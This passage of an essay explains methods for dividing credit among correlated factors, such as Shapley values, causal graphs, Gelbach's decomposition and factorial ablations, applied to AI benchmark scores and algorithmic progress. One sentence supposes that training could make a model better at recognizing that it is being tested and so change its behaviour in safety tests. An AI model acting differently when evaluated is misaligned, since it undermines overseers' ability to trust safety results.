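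Grömping accepts exclusion when the purpose is prediction, since a factor with a zero coefficient is useless to someone who has all the others. She rejects it as a general requirement for causal questions, because two different causal structures can produce the same regression, and a zero coefficient means something different in each. If chips get cheaper over time, so that developers use more compute and scores rise, then date affects scores through compute, and giving it a zero share would be misleading. If instead larger training runs take longer and delay a model's release, date has no effect on the score, and a zero share is right. The three correlations among date, compute and score could be identical in both cases.

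Grömping therefore defends the Shapley value's transfer of credit to the weaker factor as a precaution when the causal structure is uncertain. But the resulting share is not a correct estimate of date's effect in either case. Date explains 0.41 of the variance through compute in the first case and has no effect in the second, while its Shapley share is 0.205, halfway between the two.

Feldman replies that anyone interested in indirect effects should state the causal chain they assume and calculate the indirect effects. For a chain from date to compute to score, his formula multiplies the R-squared of each link, giving 0.64 × 0.64 = 0.41. This answers a definite question, but the analyst has to defend the chain with evidence from outside the regression. Other researchers have built causal assumptions into the Shapley value.

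The choice of rule matters in real data too. In the *Psychology Today* survey, age and years of marriage have a correlation of 0.78, about the same as compute and date in the invented example. Feldman used them with five other factors to explain how happy people said their marriages were. Age had a small coefficient that was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The Shapley value gave age 20% of the explained variance and years of marriage 35%, while PMVD gave them 4% and 59%. Grömping suggests that applying both rules and comparing the results can be instructive. A large difference shows that the conclusion depends on how the rules treat correlated factors.

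### The list of factors

Even after averaging over orders, the analyst still influences the result by choosing which factors to list. Suppose the analyst enters compute twice, as the number of operations and as chip-hours, and the two measures rise and fall exactly together. The second measure adds no information, so R-squared stays at 0.65. But date now comes before both compute measures in only a third of the orders. Its Shapley share is (0.49 + 0.01 + 0.01) / 3 = 0.17, and the total for compute rises from 0.40 to 0.48. With ten copies of compute, the compute total would reach 0.60.

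If the analyst instead enters date twice, compute's share falls to (0.64 + 0.16 + 0.16) / 3 = 0.32. The two copies of date together receive 0.33, so date now seems slightly more important than compute.

Real lists rarely contain exact duplicates, but they often contain closely correlated measures, and the shares depend on how many of these the analyst includes. In Feldman's analysis of marital happiness, dropping age raised the Shapley share for years of marriage from 35% to 51%. He also points out that when a company uses the rule to allocate costs, managers can gain by redefining their cost centres. A US Census Bureau working paper, *Decomposing the R-squared of a Regression Using the Shapley Value in SAS®* (2017), describes the Shapley decomposition as "robust against multicollinearity", which is true in the sense that strong correlation among the predictors doesn't prevent the calculation.

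Some other rules handle exact duplicates better. Compute's total is still 0.533 under Pratt's measure and 0.612 under PMVD. Relative weights have no definite value for exact duplicates because the stand-ins cannot be constructed in the usual way. For two nearly identical compute measures with the same correlation with the score, the total would be about 0.47. Shabuz and Garthwaite describe another way to construct stand-ins, in which duplicating one factor does not change the stand-ins for the others. With this method, date's share stays at 0.20 however many copies of compute there are, if the analyst stops at the second step of the calculation.

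Analysts who want to keep the Shapley value can put related factors into groups. The Owen value, which the game theorist Guillermo Owen introduced in 1977, averages only over orders in which the members of a group stay together. If the two compute measures form a group, the group adds 0.64 when it comes before date and 0.16 when it comes after. The group's share is again the average, 0.40, or 0.20 for each measure, and date's share returns to 0.25.

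Grouping is only a partial remedy, because the analyst has to choose the groups. In the earlier example of a leak that required both an agent's training and its network access, splitting network access into two settings reduced training's share from a half to a third. Putting the two settings in one group restores it to a half. The choice is harder if the leak required training, network access and the absence of an output filter that either the developer or the operator could have supplied. Training receives a half if the analyst groups the filter with network access as a deployment factor, but only a quarter if the analyst groups it with training as a development factor. Model size and the amount of training data pose a similar difficulty in benchmark comparisons, because together they largely determine training compute.

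### Sampling error

The calculations so far treat the correlations as exact. With a real list of models, they are estimates, and correlated factors make the coefficients less certain. The standard error of a coefficient measures how much it would typically vary from sample to sample. With all variables in standard deviations, n models and p predictors, it is:

standard error = √[(1 − R²) / (n − p − 1) × VIF]

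VIF, the variance inflation factor, is 1 / (1 − R²), where R² comes from predicting this factor with the others. For compute and date it is 1 / (1 − 0.64) = 2.78. With 50 models, the standard error is √(0.35 / 47 × 2.78), or about 0.14. Date's coefficient of 0.17 therefore has a 95% confidence interval of about −0.12 to 0.46, which includes both zero and a substantial effect. This estimate is about as precise as one from 20 models would be if compute and date were uncorrelated and the unexplained variance were the same. If the estimate stayed at 0.17, the analyst would need about 140 models for the interval to exclude zero.

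Date's unique contribution is even less certain. Adding date to a regression on compute with 50 models raises R-squared by 0.01, but adding a column of random numbers would raise it by about 0.0075 on average.

Small errors in the correlations affect some rules more than others. If date's correlation with the score were 0.75 instead of 0.70, which could easily happen with 50 models, compute's part of the explained variance would fall from 62% to 56% under the Shapley value and from 94% to 77% under PMVD. In Grömping's simulations, which used four predictors and samples of 100 or 1,000, PMVD shares were also distinctly more variable than Shapley shares when the predictors were positively correlated, although PMVD did well when some of the true coefficients were zero.

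Analysts usually estimate the uncertainty of a share by bootstrapping. They draw 50 models at random with replacement from the original 50, so some appear more than once and others not at all. Then they recalculate the shares and repeat, often thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results for each share form its interval. In some of Grömping's simulations, such intervals for Shapley shares missed the true value up to about twice as often as they should have, so a nominal 95% interval might miss it 10% of the time. A Shapley share can't be negative, so an interval that stays above zero does not show that the factor matters.

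An interval for the difference between two shares is more useful for ranking the factors. With two factors, the difference between their Shapley shares equals the difference between their squared correlations with the outcome, here 0.64 − 0.49 = 0.15. For 50 independent models with normally distributed data, a standard large-sample formula gives a 95% interval of roughly −0.01 to 0.31. The interval includes zero, so even the ranking of compute above date is slightly uncertain. Models from the same developer often share data and methods, so they are not independent. An analyst should resample whole families of models instead of individual ones, which will usually widen the intervals.

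## Using causal knowledge to fix the order

Knowing what causes what can sometimes show whether to count date or compute first, which correlations can't do. If the passage of time leads developers to use more compute, and compute has no effect on the date, that is a reason to count date first. Several attribution methods use this kind of knowledge, and most start from a causal graph.

### Causal graphs

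A causal graph is a diagram in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly affects the second, and the arrows never form a loop. A variable's parents are the variables with arrows pointing to it. According to *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (Janzing, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2020), such a graph is causal when each variable behaves the same way whether someone sets its parents to certain values or the parents happen to take those values. Mere predictors don't meet this condition. Release date predicts benchmark scores, but keeping a finished model in storage for a year would not raise its score. In a causal graph, "date" therefore has to mean the state of the field when the developer built the model, including the chips and methods available.

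To estimate one variable's effect on another, an analyst has to decide which other variables to control for, and that depends on which variables cause which. A confounder is a common cause of both variables. Well-funded developers buy more compute and also hire better engineers, so funding confounds the relation between compute and score. The analyst will attribute some of the engineers' contribution to compute unless the comparison is between developers with similar funding. Algorithm quality can also be a confounder if developers save their largest training runs for algorithms they already know to be good.

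A mediator is a variable through which a factor produces part of its effect. For example, training on mathematics problems might lead a model to write out longer reasoning, which in turn leads to more correct answers. Comparing only answers of equal length removes this part of the training's effect, which is a mistake if the analyst wants the total effect. Similarly, if training improves a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested, and this changes its behaviour in safety tests, that ability is a mediator.

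A collider is a common effect, and selecting on it creates a false association between its causes. Suppose 100 models are split equally among the four combinations of high or low compute and good or poor data. A leaderboard lists the 75 models that have high compute, good data, or both. All 25 low-compute models on the list have good data, but only 25 of the 50 high-compute models do. Compute and data quality are therefore negatively correlated on the leaderboard, although neither affects the other and they are uncorrelated across all 100 models.

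### Compute and date under two graphs

Suppose that date affects the score directly, through better algorithms, and indirectly, because cheaper chips lead developers to use more compute. In the running example, a model built one standard deviation later has 0.8 standard deviations more compute, and each standard deviation of compute raises the score by 0.667 standard deviations. The indirect effect is 0.8 × 0.667 = 0.53 and the direct effect is 0.17, for a total effect of 0.70. Because date affects both compute and the score, it confounds the relationship between them, so the effect of compute is its coefficient of 0.667 rather than its correlation of 0.8 with the score.

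Date should then come first when we divide the variance, which gives date 0.49 and compute 0.16. About three quarters of date's effect passes through compute, so compute's smaller share does not mean that it matters little.

The graph divides date's effect between the direct and indirect paths, but not its share of the variance. The squares of the two effects are 0.028 and 0.284, which leaves 0.178 of the 0.49. This remainder is the mixed term from the first section, and it belongs to the two paths jointly.

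Now suppose that a wave of investment affects both compute and release date. It pays for larger training runs, leads companies to release more models at later dates, and improves scores in other ways, such as by attracting better researchers. Compute and date don't affect each other, so there is no causal reason to put either first.

The missing variable also makes the coefficients wrong. Suppose that investment correlates 0.894 with both compute and date, that its direct effect on the score is 0.335, that compute's effect is 0.5, and that date has no effect at all. These values reproduce the three correlations in the example exactly:

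- compute and date: 0.894 × 0.894 = 0.8
- compute and score: 0.5 + 0.894 × 0.335 = 0.8
- date and score: 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.894 × 0.335 = 0.7

A regression on compute and date would still give coefficients of 0.667 and 0.167, and every division rule in the previous section would give date a positive share. Switching rules wouldn't help, because they all use the same two predictors. The analyst has to measure investment or find a comparison in which it doesn't vary.

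### Gelbach's decomposition of a coefficient

Researchers often study indirect effects by adding controls to a regression and seeing how a coefficient changes. In a regression of the score on date alone, date's coefficient is 0.70. Adding compute lowers it to 0.167, and the difference of 0.533 seems to be the part that compute accounts for. But with several controls, the amount credited to each depends on the order in which the analyst adds them.

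*When Do Covariates Matter?* (Gelbach, 2016) avoids this problem with the omitted-variables-bias formula, which gives the change in a coefficient when a regression leaves variables out. For each control, the analyst multiplies the control's coefficient in the full regression by the slope from a separate regression of that control on date. The products add up to the whole change in date's coefficient.

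Suppose the analyst also knows how much training data each model used. Data volume correlates at 0.7 with date, 0.8 with compute and 0.79 with the score. The full regression then has coefficients of 0.1 for date, 0.4 for compute and 0.4 for data.

| Method | Credited to compute | Credited to data | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add compute, then data | 0.53 | 0.07 | 0.60 |
| Add data, then compute | 0.19 | 0.41 | 0.60 |
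| Gelbach's decomposition | 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 | 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 | 0.60 |

Gelbach's result takes every coefficient from the full regression, so it doesn't depend on the order, but it does assume that the full regression is right. The arithmetic is the same whether a control is a mediator or a confounder. The 0.60 is an indirect effect of date if compute and data are mediators, but a bias that the controls have removed if they are confounders.

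Another difficulty is that one mediator may affect another. If developers with more compute collect more data to make use of it, part of date's effect runs through compute and then data. Gelbach's formula attributes that part of the effect to data, the last step before the score, even though a shortage of compute would have prevented that part of the effect.

### Shapley values that respect causal order

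The Shapley value averages over every order of the factors, including orders that put an effect before its cause. In *Asymmetric Shapley values*, Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019) propose averaging only over orders in which known causes precede their effects. This keeps three of Shapley's four conditions and drops symmetry, which requires equal credit for two factors that always add the same amount. They argue that if one factor completely determines another, an analyst may reasonably want to give all the credit to the first.

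The method needs only a partial order. If the analyst knows that date comes before compute and data, but not how compute and data are related, two of the six possible orders remain. Date receives 0.49 of the variance in both, and averaging over them gives compute about 0.10 and data about 0.12.

Frye and colleagues developed the method to explain the predictions of machine-learning models. They trained a neural network on US census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, then required age, sex, native country and race to come before the eight other features, such as education and occupation. Sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, about 3% of the model's accuracy. Sex predicts marital status, occupation and working hours, and much of the credit had gone to those features in the ordinary calculation.

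Even when the causal graph is known, the analyst must choose whether to put causes or effects first. Frye and colleagues also describe a version that puts effects before their causes, for explanations that favour immediate causes over root causes. With compute and date, this version would give compute 0.64 and date 0.01, even if everyone agreed that date affects compute.

*Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Claassen and colleagues, 2020) keeps all the orders and instead uses the graph to change what it means to add a factor. For Frye and colleagues, adding date means learning a model's date, which also provides information about its compute. In a causal Shapley value, adding date means setting it, so compute changes only if the graph has an arrow from date to compute.

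For a model built one standard deviation later than average, with compute 1.2 standard deviations above average, the regression predicts a score 0.167 × 1 + 0.667 × 1.2 = 0.97 standard deviations above average.

| Method | Assumed graph | Date | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Shapley | Date affects compute | 0.70 | 0.27 |
| Causal Shapley | Date affects compute | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| Causal Shapley | A third cause affects both | 0.17 | 0.80 |

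In the second row, setting date first raises the prediction by 0.70, of which 0.53 comes through compute. Setting date after compute adds only 0.17, because compute is already fixed. The average of the two is 0.43. In the third row, setting date never changes compute, so the order doesn't matter.

These numbers divide up the predicted score, and they may differ from what each variable contributed to the actual score. A causal Shapley value is calculated from the prediction formula, so it keeps any bias the formula has from missing variables. If investment were the third cause, with the effects given earlier, date would have contributed nothing to this model's actual score and compute would have contributed 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.60.

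Heskes and colleagues prefer to keep all the orders, and they illustrate why with a network that outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is on, and 0 otherwise. When the output is 1, each input has a Shapley value of 1/4. If the analyst adds an arrow from the first input to the second to represent an effect of zero strength, the asymmetric values become 0 and 1/2, but the causal Shapley values don't change. They suggest that asymmetric values may still be preferable when there is a clear order in time.

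Causal Shapley values require more knowledge than a partial order. An analyst who can't order a set of correlated factors must also decide whether those factors share a hidden cause or affect one another. *shapr* (2025), a software package that calculates both kinds of value, requires the user to specify this.

Janzing and colleagues instead measure how much each variable adds to what it inherited from its causes. In their example, a delay to train A delays train B, which in turn delays train C. B's intrinsic contribution excludes the delay it passed on from A. To calculate this contribution, the analyst writes the outcome in terms of each variable's own independent variation, called noise, and measures how much knowing each noise term reduces uncertainty about the outcome. When the reduction depends on the order in which the noise terms become known, the analyst takes the Shapley average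 over all orders.

If date affects compute, the score in the running example equals 0.70 × date + 0.667 × (compute not explained by date) + unexplained variation. The three terms are uncorrelated, so their variances add up: 0.49 for date, 0.16 for compute and 0.35 unexplained. In this linear case, intrinsic contributions equal sequential shares in causal order.

The method keeps each variable's usual dependence on its causes, but it needs the equations that describe this dependence, and several equations can fit the same data. Janzing and colleagues give the example of a text encrypted with a random key. Without the key, the encrypted version is statistically unrelated to the original, so no amount of data on these two alone could show whether the equations should describe the encryption or treat the encrypted version as pure noise. Each bit of the text has an intrinsic contribution of half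 a bit in the first case and zero in the second.

### Why a model's accuracy falls after release

Developers face a practical version of the problem when a model performs worse after release than in testing. The inputs may have changed, or the relation between inputs and correct labels may have. These changes need different remedies. Collecting more examples of a rare type of input won't help much if the old labels no longer apply.

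Suppose a company's model flags fraudulent messages. Unusual messages make up 20% of the total in testing and 50% after release. Fraudsters also start copying honest customers' wording, which lowers the model's accuracy from 95% to 90% on ordinary messages and from 80% to 60% on unusual ones.

| | Old relation to labels | New relation to labels |
|---|---|---|
| Old mix of messages | 92% | 84% |
| New mix of messages | 87.5% | 75% |

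Accuracy falls by 17 points. If the analyst changes the mix first, the mix accounts for 4.5 points of the fall and the fraudsters' new wording for 12.5. If the analyst changes the wording first, the mix accounts for 9 points and the wording for 8. Averaging the two orders gives 6.75 points for the mix and 10.25 for the wording, the same as Kitagawa's two-component method.

Budhathoki, Janzing and colleagues (2021), in *Why did the distribution change?*, generalize this calculation to any causal graph. Each variable has a mechanism, the rule that determines its distribution given its parents. The analyst replaces old mechanisms with new ones, one at a time, and records how the outcome changes. These changes depend on the order of replacement, so the method uses the Shapley average. Defining the factors as mechanisms prevents one change from being counted several times. If only the first variable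 in a chain has a new mechanism, the distributions of all later variables will also change, but only the first variable will receive credit.

They applied the method to the income gap between men and women in 30,718 records from the 1994 US census. Their graph had arrows from education to occupation and from both to income. Nearly all of the gap came from the mechanism for occupation, meaning that men and women with the same level of education had different occupations. The graph treats gender as a label for the two groups and leaves out variables such as age and working hours, and the result depends heavily on that choice of variables.

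In *Why did the Model Fail?*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2022) extend the approach from the distribution of an outcome to the performance of a predictive model. The main obstacle is that nobody has observed the model with some mechanisms old and others new. They estimate its performance in these cases by reweighting the old data, giving more weight to examples that are more common under the new mechanisms. This works only if the old data include examples of everything that occurs in the new data.

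One of their experiments simulates releasing a model that predicts deaths in intensive care. They trained it on records from four hospitals in the Midwest and tested it on 250 patients from four hospitals in the South. They removed some older patients from the training data so that they would know one cause of the decline in advance. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, was 0.0366 higher (worse) in the South. The method attributed 0.0108 of this, or 29.5%, to the difference in age. After they added older patients to the training data and retrained the model, the gap between the regions shrank by 36.6%.

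The experiment shows that the method can detect a known cause in realistic data and that acting on the result can help. It doesn't verify the 29.5%, because the researchers created part of the age difference but did not know its true share of the decline. The reduction after retraining also doesn't verify it, since that measures the benefit of a new model, not a part of the old model's error.

The method also needs the correct causal graph. Zhang and colleagues describe two cases in which a model that predicts Y from X loses the same amount of performance. In one, X causes Y and the average of X has shifted, so all of the loss is due to X. In the other, Y causes X and the average of Y has shifted, so all of the loss is due to Y. In a simulation where only the relation between X and Y had changed, the method attributed none of the loss to the inputs when it used the correct graph, but divided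 the loss between two mechanisms when the arrow was reversed.

Later researchers have improved the calculation or reduced what it requires. *Multiply-Robust Causal Change Attribution* (Quintas-Martinez, Bahadori and colleagues, 2024) combines reweighting with regression, so the estimates remain valid even if some of the statistical models are wrong. The method takes the causal graph as given, so it does not protect against errors in the graph. *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* (2025) applies the method of replacing mechanisms to maps of deployed machine-learning systems, whose designers should know at least some of the arrows.

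Other methods don't need a full causal graph. Feng, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies*, first split a performance gap into a part due to changes in the inputs and a part due to changes in how the inputs relate to the labels. They then measure how important individual variables are to each part. Lyu, Turcan and Wilder (2025), in *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution*, look for a small set of features that explains the performance lost when that relation changes. These results can help a developer decide where to look, but without causal knowledge they can't show whether changing a particular variable would restore the model's performance.

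### Disputed graphs

One objection to all these methods is that they replace a dispute about order with a dispute about the causal graph. Budhathoki and colleagues accept that data that can't identify the graph can't identify the Shapley shares either. Programs that infer graphs from data often find a class of graphs that fit equally well.

An analyst can report the results under each plausible graph. All four graphs below are consistent with the correlations in the running example. The second represents the earlier case in which larger training runs delay a model's release.

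| Graph | Date's share | Compute's share | Investment's share | Total effect of compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date affects compute, and both affect the score | 0.49 | 0.16 | – | 0.67 |
| Compute affects date, and both affect the score | 0.01 | 0.64 | – | 0.80 |
| Investment affects compute, date and score; compute also affects the score | 0 | 0.05 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Investment affects compute, date and score; neither compute nor date affects the score | 0 | 0 | 0.70 | 0 |

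The shares follow causal order, with investment first in graphs that include it. Under the first three graphs, compute's share ranges from 0.05 to 0.64, but its effect ranges only from 0.50 to 0.80. Someone who accepts that one of these three graphs is right, without knowing which, can conclude that more compute raises scores substantially but can't say whether date matters.

Under the fourth graph, even the conclusion about compute does not follow. Few researchers would find this graph plausible, but their reasons come from outside the list of models. A developer could rule it out by training the same model with different amounts of compute and leaving everything else unchanged.

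## Experiments that vary the factors separately

Compute and release date are correlated among published models because developers trained later models with more compute. An experimenter can separate the two by training the same model with little compute and with a lot, or by pairing an old data set with a new architecture. If every level of one factor occurs equally often with every level of the others, the factors are uncorrelated, and the variance each one explains no longer depends on the order in which they enter the analysis. The factors may still interact, and the experimenter can detect an interaction only by testing the relevant factors in combination.

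### Adding a component and removing one

Engineers usually test a component either by adding it to a simple baseline or by removing it from the finished system (the usual meaning of "ablation"). The first test measures what the component contributes when it is added before the others, and the second measures what it contributes when it is added last.

In the earlier harness example, the score was 20% with neither change, 40% with only the new model, 30% with only the new harness and 70% with both.

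| Experiment | Model | Harness | Sum | Actual joint gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add one new part to the old system | 20 | 10 | 30 | 50 |
| Remove one new part from the new system | 40 | 30 | 70 | 50 |
| Average of the two | 30 | 20 | 50 | 50 |

The contributions measured in the first experiment add up to 20 points less than the total gain, and those in the second add up to 20 points more. Both discrepancies equal the interaction, 70 − 40 − 30 + 20 = 20. This is also how much more a part contributes when it is added last than when it is added first.

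The pattern reverses when two components do the same job. Suppose two techniques both prevent unstable training, and a model scores 50 with neither, 60 with either one alone and 62 with both. Adding either technique to the model with neither raises the score by 10 points, but removing either from the model with both lowers it by only 2. A developer who saw only the ablation results might decide that neither technique mattered, drop both and lose 12 points.

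Measuring each component's contribution both when it is added first and when it is added last takes at most 2k + 2 configurations for k components. If the two contributions differ, the component interacts with at least one other. If components interact only in pairs, the average of the two contributions is exactly the component's Shapley value, and these averages add up to the joint gain. A sum that differs from the joint gain therefore means that three or more components are interacting at once.

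### Testing combinations

A full factorial experiment tests every combination. With two versions of each component, three components require 8 configurations, seven require 128 and ten require 1,024. A component's average effect is the mean score of the configurations that include it minus the mean score of those that don't.

When an experiment tests every combination of components, each run provides information about every component. With three components, each either included or left out, there are 8 runs, and each average effect compares four runs with four others. Changing one component at a time would require only four configurations, but the experimenter would have to run each four times, for a total of 16 runs, to measure the effects as precisely.

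For larger numbers of components, statisticians use fractional factorial designs, which test a carefully chosen subset of the combinations. These designs need fewer runs, but they can't distinguish certain effects from one another, a problem called aliasing. Suppose an experiment with three components, A, B and C, tests only four of the eight combinations: each component alone, and all three together. A does nothing, while B and C add 10 points to a baseline of 50, but only when both are present. Each component alone scores 50, and all three together score 60. The two runs with A average 55 and the two without it average 50, so A seems to add 5 points, but the difference comes from the interaction between B and C.

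Larger fractions separate more of the effects. For seven components with two versions each, the options include:

| Design | Configurations | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Add one at a time | 8 | Contribution in first place |
| Remove one at a time | 8 | Contribution in last place |
| One-sixteenth fraction | 8 | Average effects, mixed with interactions between pairs |
| One-eighth fraction | 16 | Average effects without the pair interactions, which remain mixed with one another |
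| Half fraction | 64 | Average effects and every pair interaction |
| Full factorial | 128 | All effects and interactions |

The fractional designs assume that interactions among larger groups of components are negligible. That is often reasonable, but it would be wrong for a leak that requires three separate faults.

All of these designs require a lot of compute because each configuration has to be trained several times. The best learning rate, which controls how far a model's parameters move at each training step, can differ between configurations. Results also vary with the random seed, which sets the model's starting values and often the order of its data. With three learning rates and three seeds for each configuration, the full factorial in the table requires 1,152 training runs, and removing one component at a time requires 72. At 10¹⁹ FLOP per run, the full factorial would use about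 10²² FLOP, and checking whether the results hold for larger models would take more. Most published experiments therefore either remove one component at a time or test a few bundles of components.

### The parts of a modern transformer

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, started with a small, 3.6-million-parameter transformer, the type of network behind most current language models. They replaced one modern component at a time with an older version, adjusted the learning rate, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach a fixed loss. Loss measures how poorly a model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word), so lower is better. A component's compute-equivalent gain is the compute needed with the older version divided by the compute needed with the modern one.

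| Modern component | Older version | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU | 1.17 |
| Rotary encoding of token positions | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44 |
| Normalization before each layer | Normalization after it | 1.87 |
| RMSNorm, a simpler normalization | LayerNorm | 1.09 |
| Cosine learning-rate schedule | Inverse square-root schedule | Under 1.05 |

If these gains were independent, they would multiply to about 3.55. To test this, Gundlach and colleagues replaced all the components at once and called the result the Retro Transformer. The modern version was only 1.33 times as efficient as this one.

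They also compared the modern transformer with a long short-term memory network (LSTM), an earlier design that reads text in sequence and keeps a running memory. The joint gain was 7.9 times, while multiplying the separate gains gave 21.7 times. (An earlier version of the paper gave 6.28 and 16.66.) Nearly all of the discrepancy comes from the components in the table, because the step from the LSTM to the Retro Transformer contributes a factor of about 6 to both totals (7.9 / 1.33 ≈ 5.9 and 21.7 / 3.55 ≈ 6.1).

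The size of the interaction is uncertain because it depends on how the joint gain is estimated. The joint gain of 1.33 comes from curves fitted to models of many sizes. When Gundlach and colleagues used individual training curves instead, it was 2.7. The second figure is arguably the fairer comparison because the separate gains come from models of a single size. Using it reduces the excess from a factor of 2.7 (3.55 / 1.33) to 1.3 (3.55 / 2.7). The interaction has the same sign either way, but the evidence that it is large is weak.

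The researchers explain the result with an analogy. A Model T engine might perform far worse in a modern car than in a Model T, because it doesn't fit the other parts. Anyone who swapped old parts into the modern car one at a time would therefore overestimate how much each modern part had improved it. The researchers call the improvements "sub-multiplicative", but that description depends on starting with the modern system. A modern engine might also do little for a Model T. If the components interact only in pairs, adding them one at a time to the Retro Transformer would give separate gains that multiply to 1.33² / 3.55, or about 0.5, so at least one modern component would make the old model worse. With a joint gain of 2.7, the product would be about 2.1. Both products are smaller than the corresponding joint gain, so a team that ran the experiment in this direction would have called the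 improvements super-multiplicative.

### Gains that grow with compute

Compute can itself interact with an algorithm. Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers with about 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with about 1.6 to 20.5 million, then fitted a curve to the best results of each type:

loss − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

C is training compute and A is a constant for each type of model. The 1.9 is an estimate of the loss a perfect model would still have, because text is partly unpredictable. The exponent α, which shows how quickly the loss falls as compute increases, was 0.067 for the LSTM, 0.089 for the Retro Transformer and 0.093 for the modern Transformer.

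To match a Retro Transformer trained with compute C, an LSTM needs compute proportional to C^(0.089 / 0.067), or C^1.33. The transformer's compute advantage therefore grows in proportion to C^0.33, roughly doubling with each tenfold increase in compute. A sixfold advantage at 10¹⁵ FLOP becomes about 1,300-fold at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the compute budget the researchers use for 2023.

They divide this advantage into two steps. The first, a factor of 352, is the switch from LSTMs to transformers that followed Kaplan scaling, an early rule for dividing compute between model size and training data. The second, a factor of 3.7, is the switch to a better rule, Chinchilla scaling. Improvements that they treat as equally useful at every scale contribute another factor of 2.6, for a total gain of about 3,360 between 2012 and 2023. (The earlier version gave 6,930.) On a logarithmic scale, the switch to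 transformers accounts for 72% of the total. These are sequential shares in historical order, which is natural here because nobody could apply a scaling rule for transformers before transformers existed.

The largest training runs used roughly 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the 2023 figure requires extending the curves to about 100,000 times as much compute, which magnifies small errors in the exponents. When Gundlach and colleagues held the loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed and changed the gap between the LSTM and transformer exponents by 25% up or down, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. They treat the modern and Retro transformers as scaling almost identically, but even the difference between exponents of 0.093 and 0.089 would roughly double the modern components' advantage over seven powers of ten. The experiments are good evidence that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew within the range tested, but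 the total of 3,360 is only as reliable as the extrapolation.

When an algorithm's gain grows with compute, its share of the total gain also depends on whether the algorithm or the compute changes first. Suppose a developer moves from an LSTM trained with 10¹⁵ FLOP to a Retro Transformer trained with 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. An LSTM would need about 1.7 × 10¹⁰ times the original compute to match the result. If the algorithm changes first, it contributes a factor of 6, or 8% of the total gain on a log scale. If compute increases first, the same fitted curves give the algorithm a factor of 1,300, or 30%.

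*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an example of the same choice inside an AI company, with invented numbers. The company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and another, with better algorithms, with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. The old algorithms would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the 2026 model, so the new ones are about 3.3 times as efficient at the new scale. If the company instead trains a small version with the new algorithms and 10²⁵ FLOP, the old algorithms might need 2.5 × 10²⁵ to match it, which would make the new ones 2.5 times as efficient at the old scale. The second figure is the right one for predicting progress with fixed compute. Davidson guesses that the two figures are close in practice because companies compare algorithms every few months, before compute has grown much. The LSTM comparison spans a much longer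 period, 11 years.

### The choice of reference

The measured speed of progress depends on the algorithm an analyst picks for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of modern transformers that use the same algorithm with increasing amounts of compute. The transformers also use mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the network processes each token. Their efficiency grows by about 63% a year relative to the LSTM, but stays constant at twice that of a dense transformer, in which the whole network processes every token.

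The 63% comes from larger training runs. If compute quadruples every year, an advantage proportional to C^0.33 grows by about 58% a year, and the modern transformer's slightly steeper curve gives about 71%. An analyst who compares each new model with an LSTM could therefore report rapid algorithmic progress even in years when no algorithms improved.

The 63% rate depends on extrapolated curves, and the zero rate depends on an assumption, drawn from other studies, that mixture of experts doubles efficiency at every scale. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, an analysis from the research organisation Forethought, disputes that assumption. It cites one study that estimates a 7-fold gain at 10²² FLOP and another that estimates a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰ FLOP. The studies disagree about the size of the gain, but in both it grows with compute. If so, progress measured against a dense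 transformer would be above zero, though the rate would still depend on the choice of reference.

The estimated gain from algorithms depends as much on the amount of compute as on the reference. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, at 10¹⁶ FLOP, algorithms may have improved efficiency by only about 20 times, less than the 32 times they attribute to hardware over ten years. A university group that trains small models and a company that trains large ones could therefore report very different gains from the same decade of research, and both could be right. Observational studies of published models have usually summarized such gains with a single rate, and one puts the total between 2012 and 2023 at 22,000 times.

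### Data sets and model recipes

Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data, because a model's loss depends on the text as well as on the model. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, avoided this problem by scoring models on OLMES, a collection of ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice benchmarks. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a public data set and a published model recipe, which specifies the architecture, optimizer and other training settings. The recipes range from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and the data sets from OpenWebText (about 9 billion tokens from pages linked by Reddit users) to UltraFineWeb (a much larger collection filtered with a trained classifier).

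One study crossed seven recipes with seven data sets in a factorial experiment, giving 49 combinations. Each combination used 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOP and one random seed, and other runs used up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the study found that better data had improved compute efficiency by 12.0 times over six years and better recipes by 3.7 times. An additive model, in which each score is the sum of a recipe effect and a data effect, accounted for 88% of the variance across the 49 combinations. The study concluded that the two kinds of improvement are mostly independent.

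The paper's own figure for the joint improvement, 1.57 times a year, compounds to 1.57⁶, or about 15 times, over six years. Independent gains would multiply to 12.0 × 3.7, or about 44 times, so it is hard to accept that the gains are independent.

An R-squared of 0.88 doesn't rule out an interaction of this size. In the harness example, an additive model accounts for 93% of the variance, yet the new model's share of the gain doubles when the order is reversed. R-squared covers the whole grid, where the large average effects of recipe and data dominate, while the comparison between 2019 and 2025 uses only the corners. With one seed per combination, the remaining 12% could be noise, interaction or both. Repeating some combinations with new seeds would show how much is noise.

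The additive model also describes benchmark points, while the gains of 12.0 and 3.7 are multiples of compute. The two scales agree only if scores rise linearly with the logarithm of compute. Part of the gap between 15 and 44 may therefore come from a nonlinear relation, or from differences in how Patel and Han estimated the separate and joint rates.

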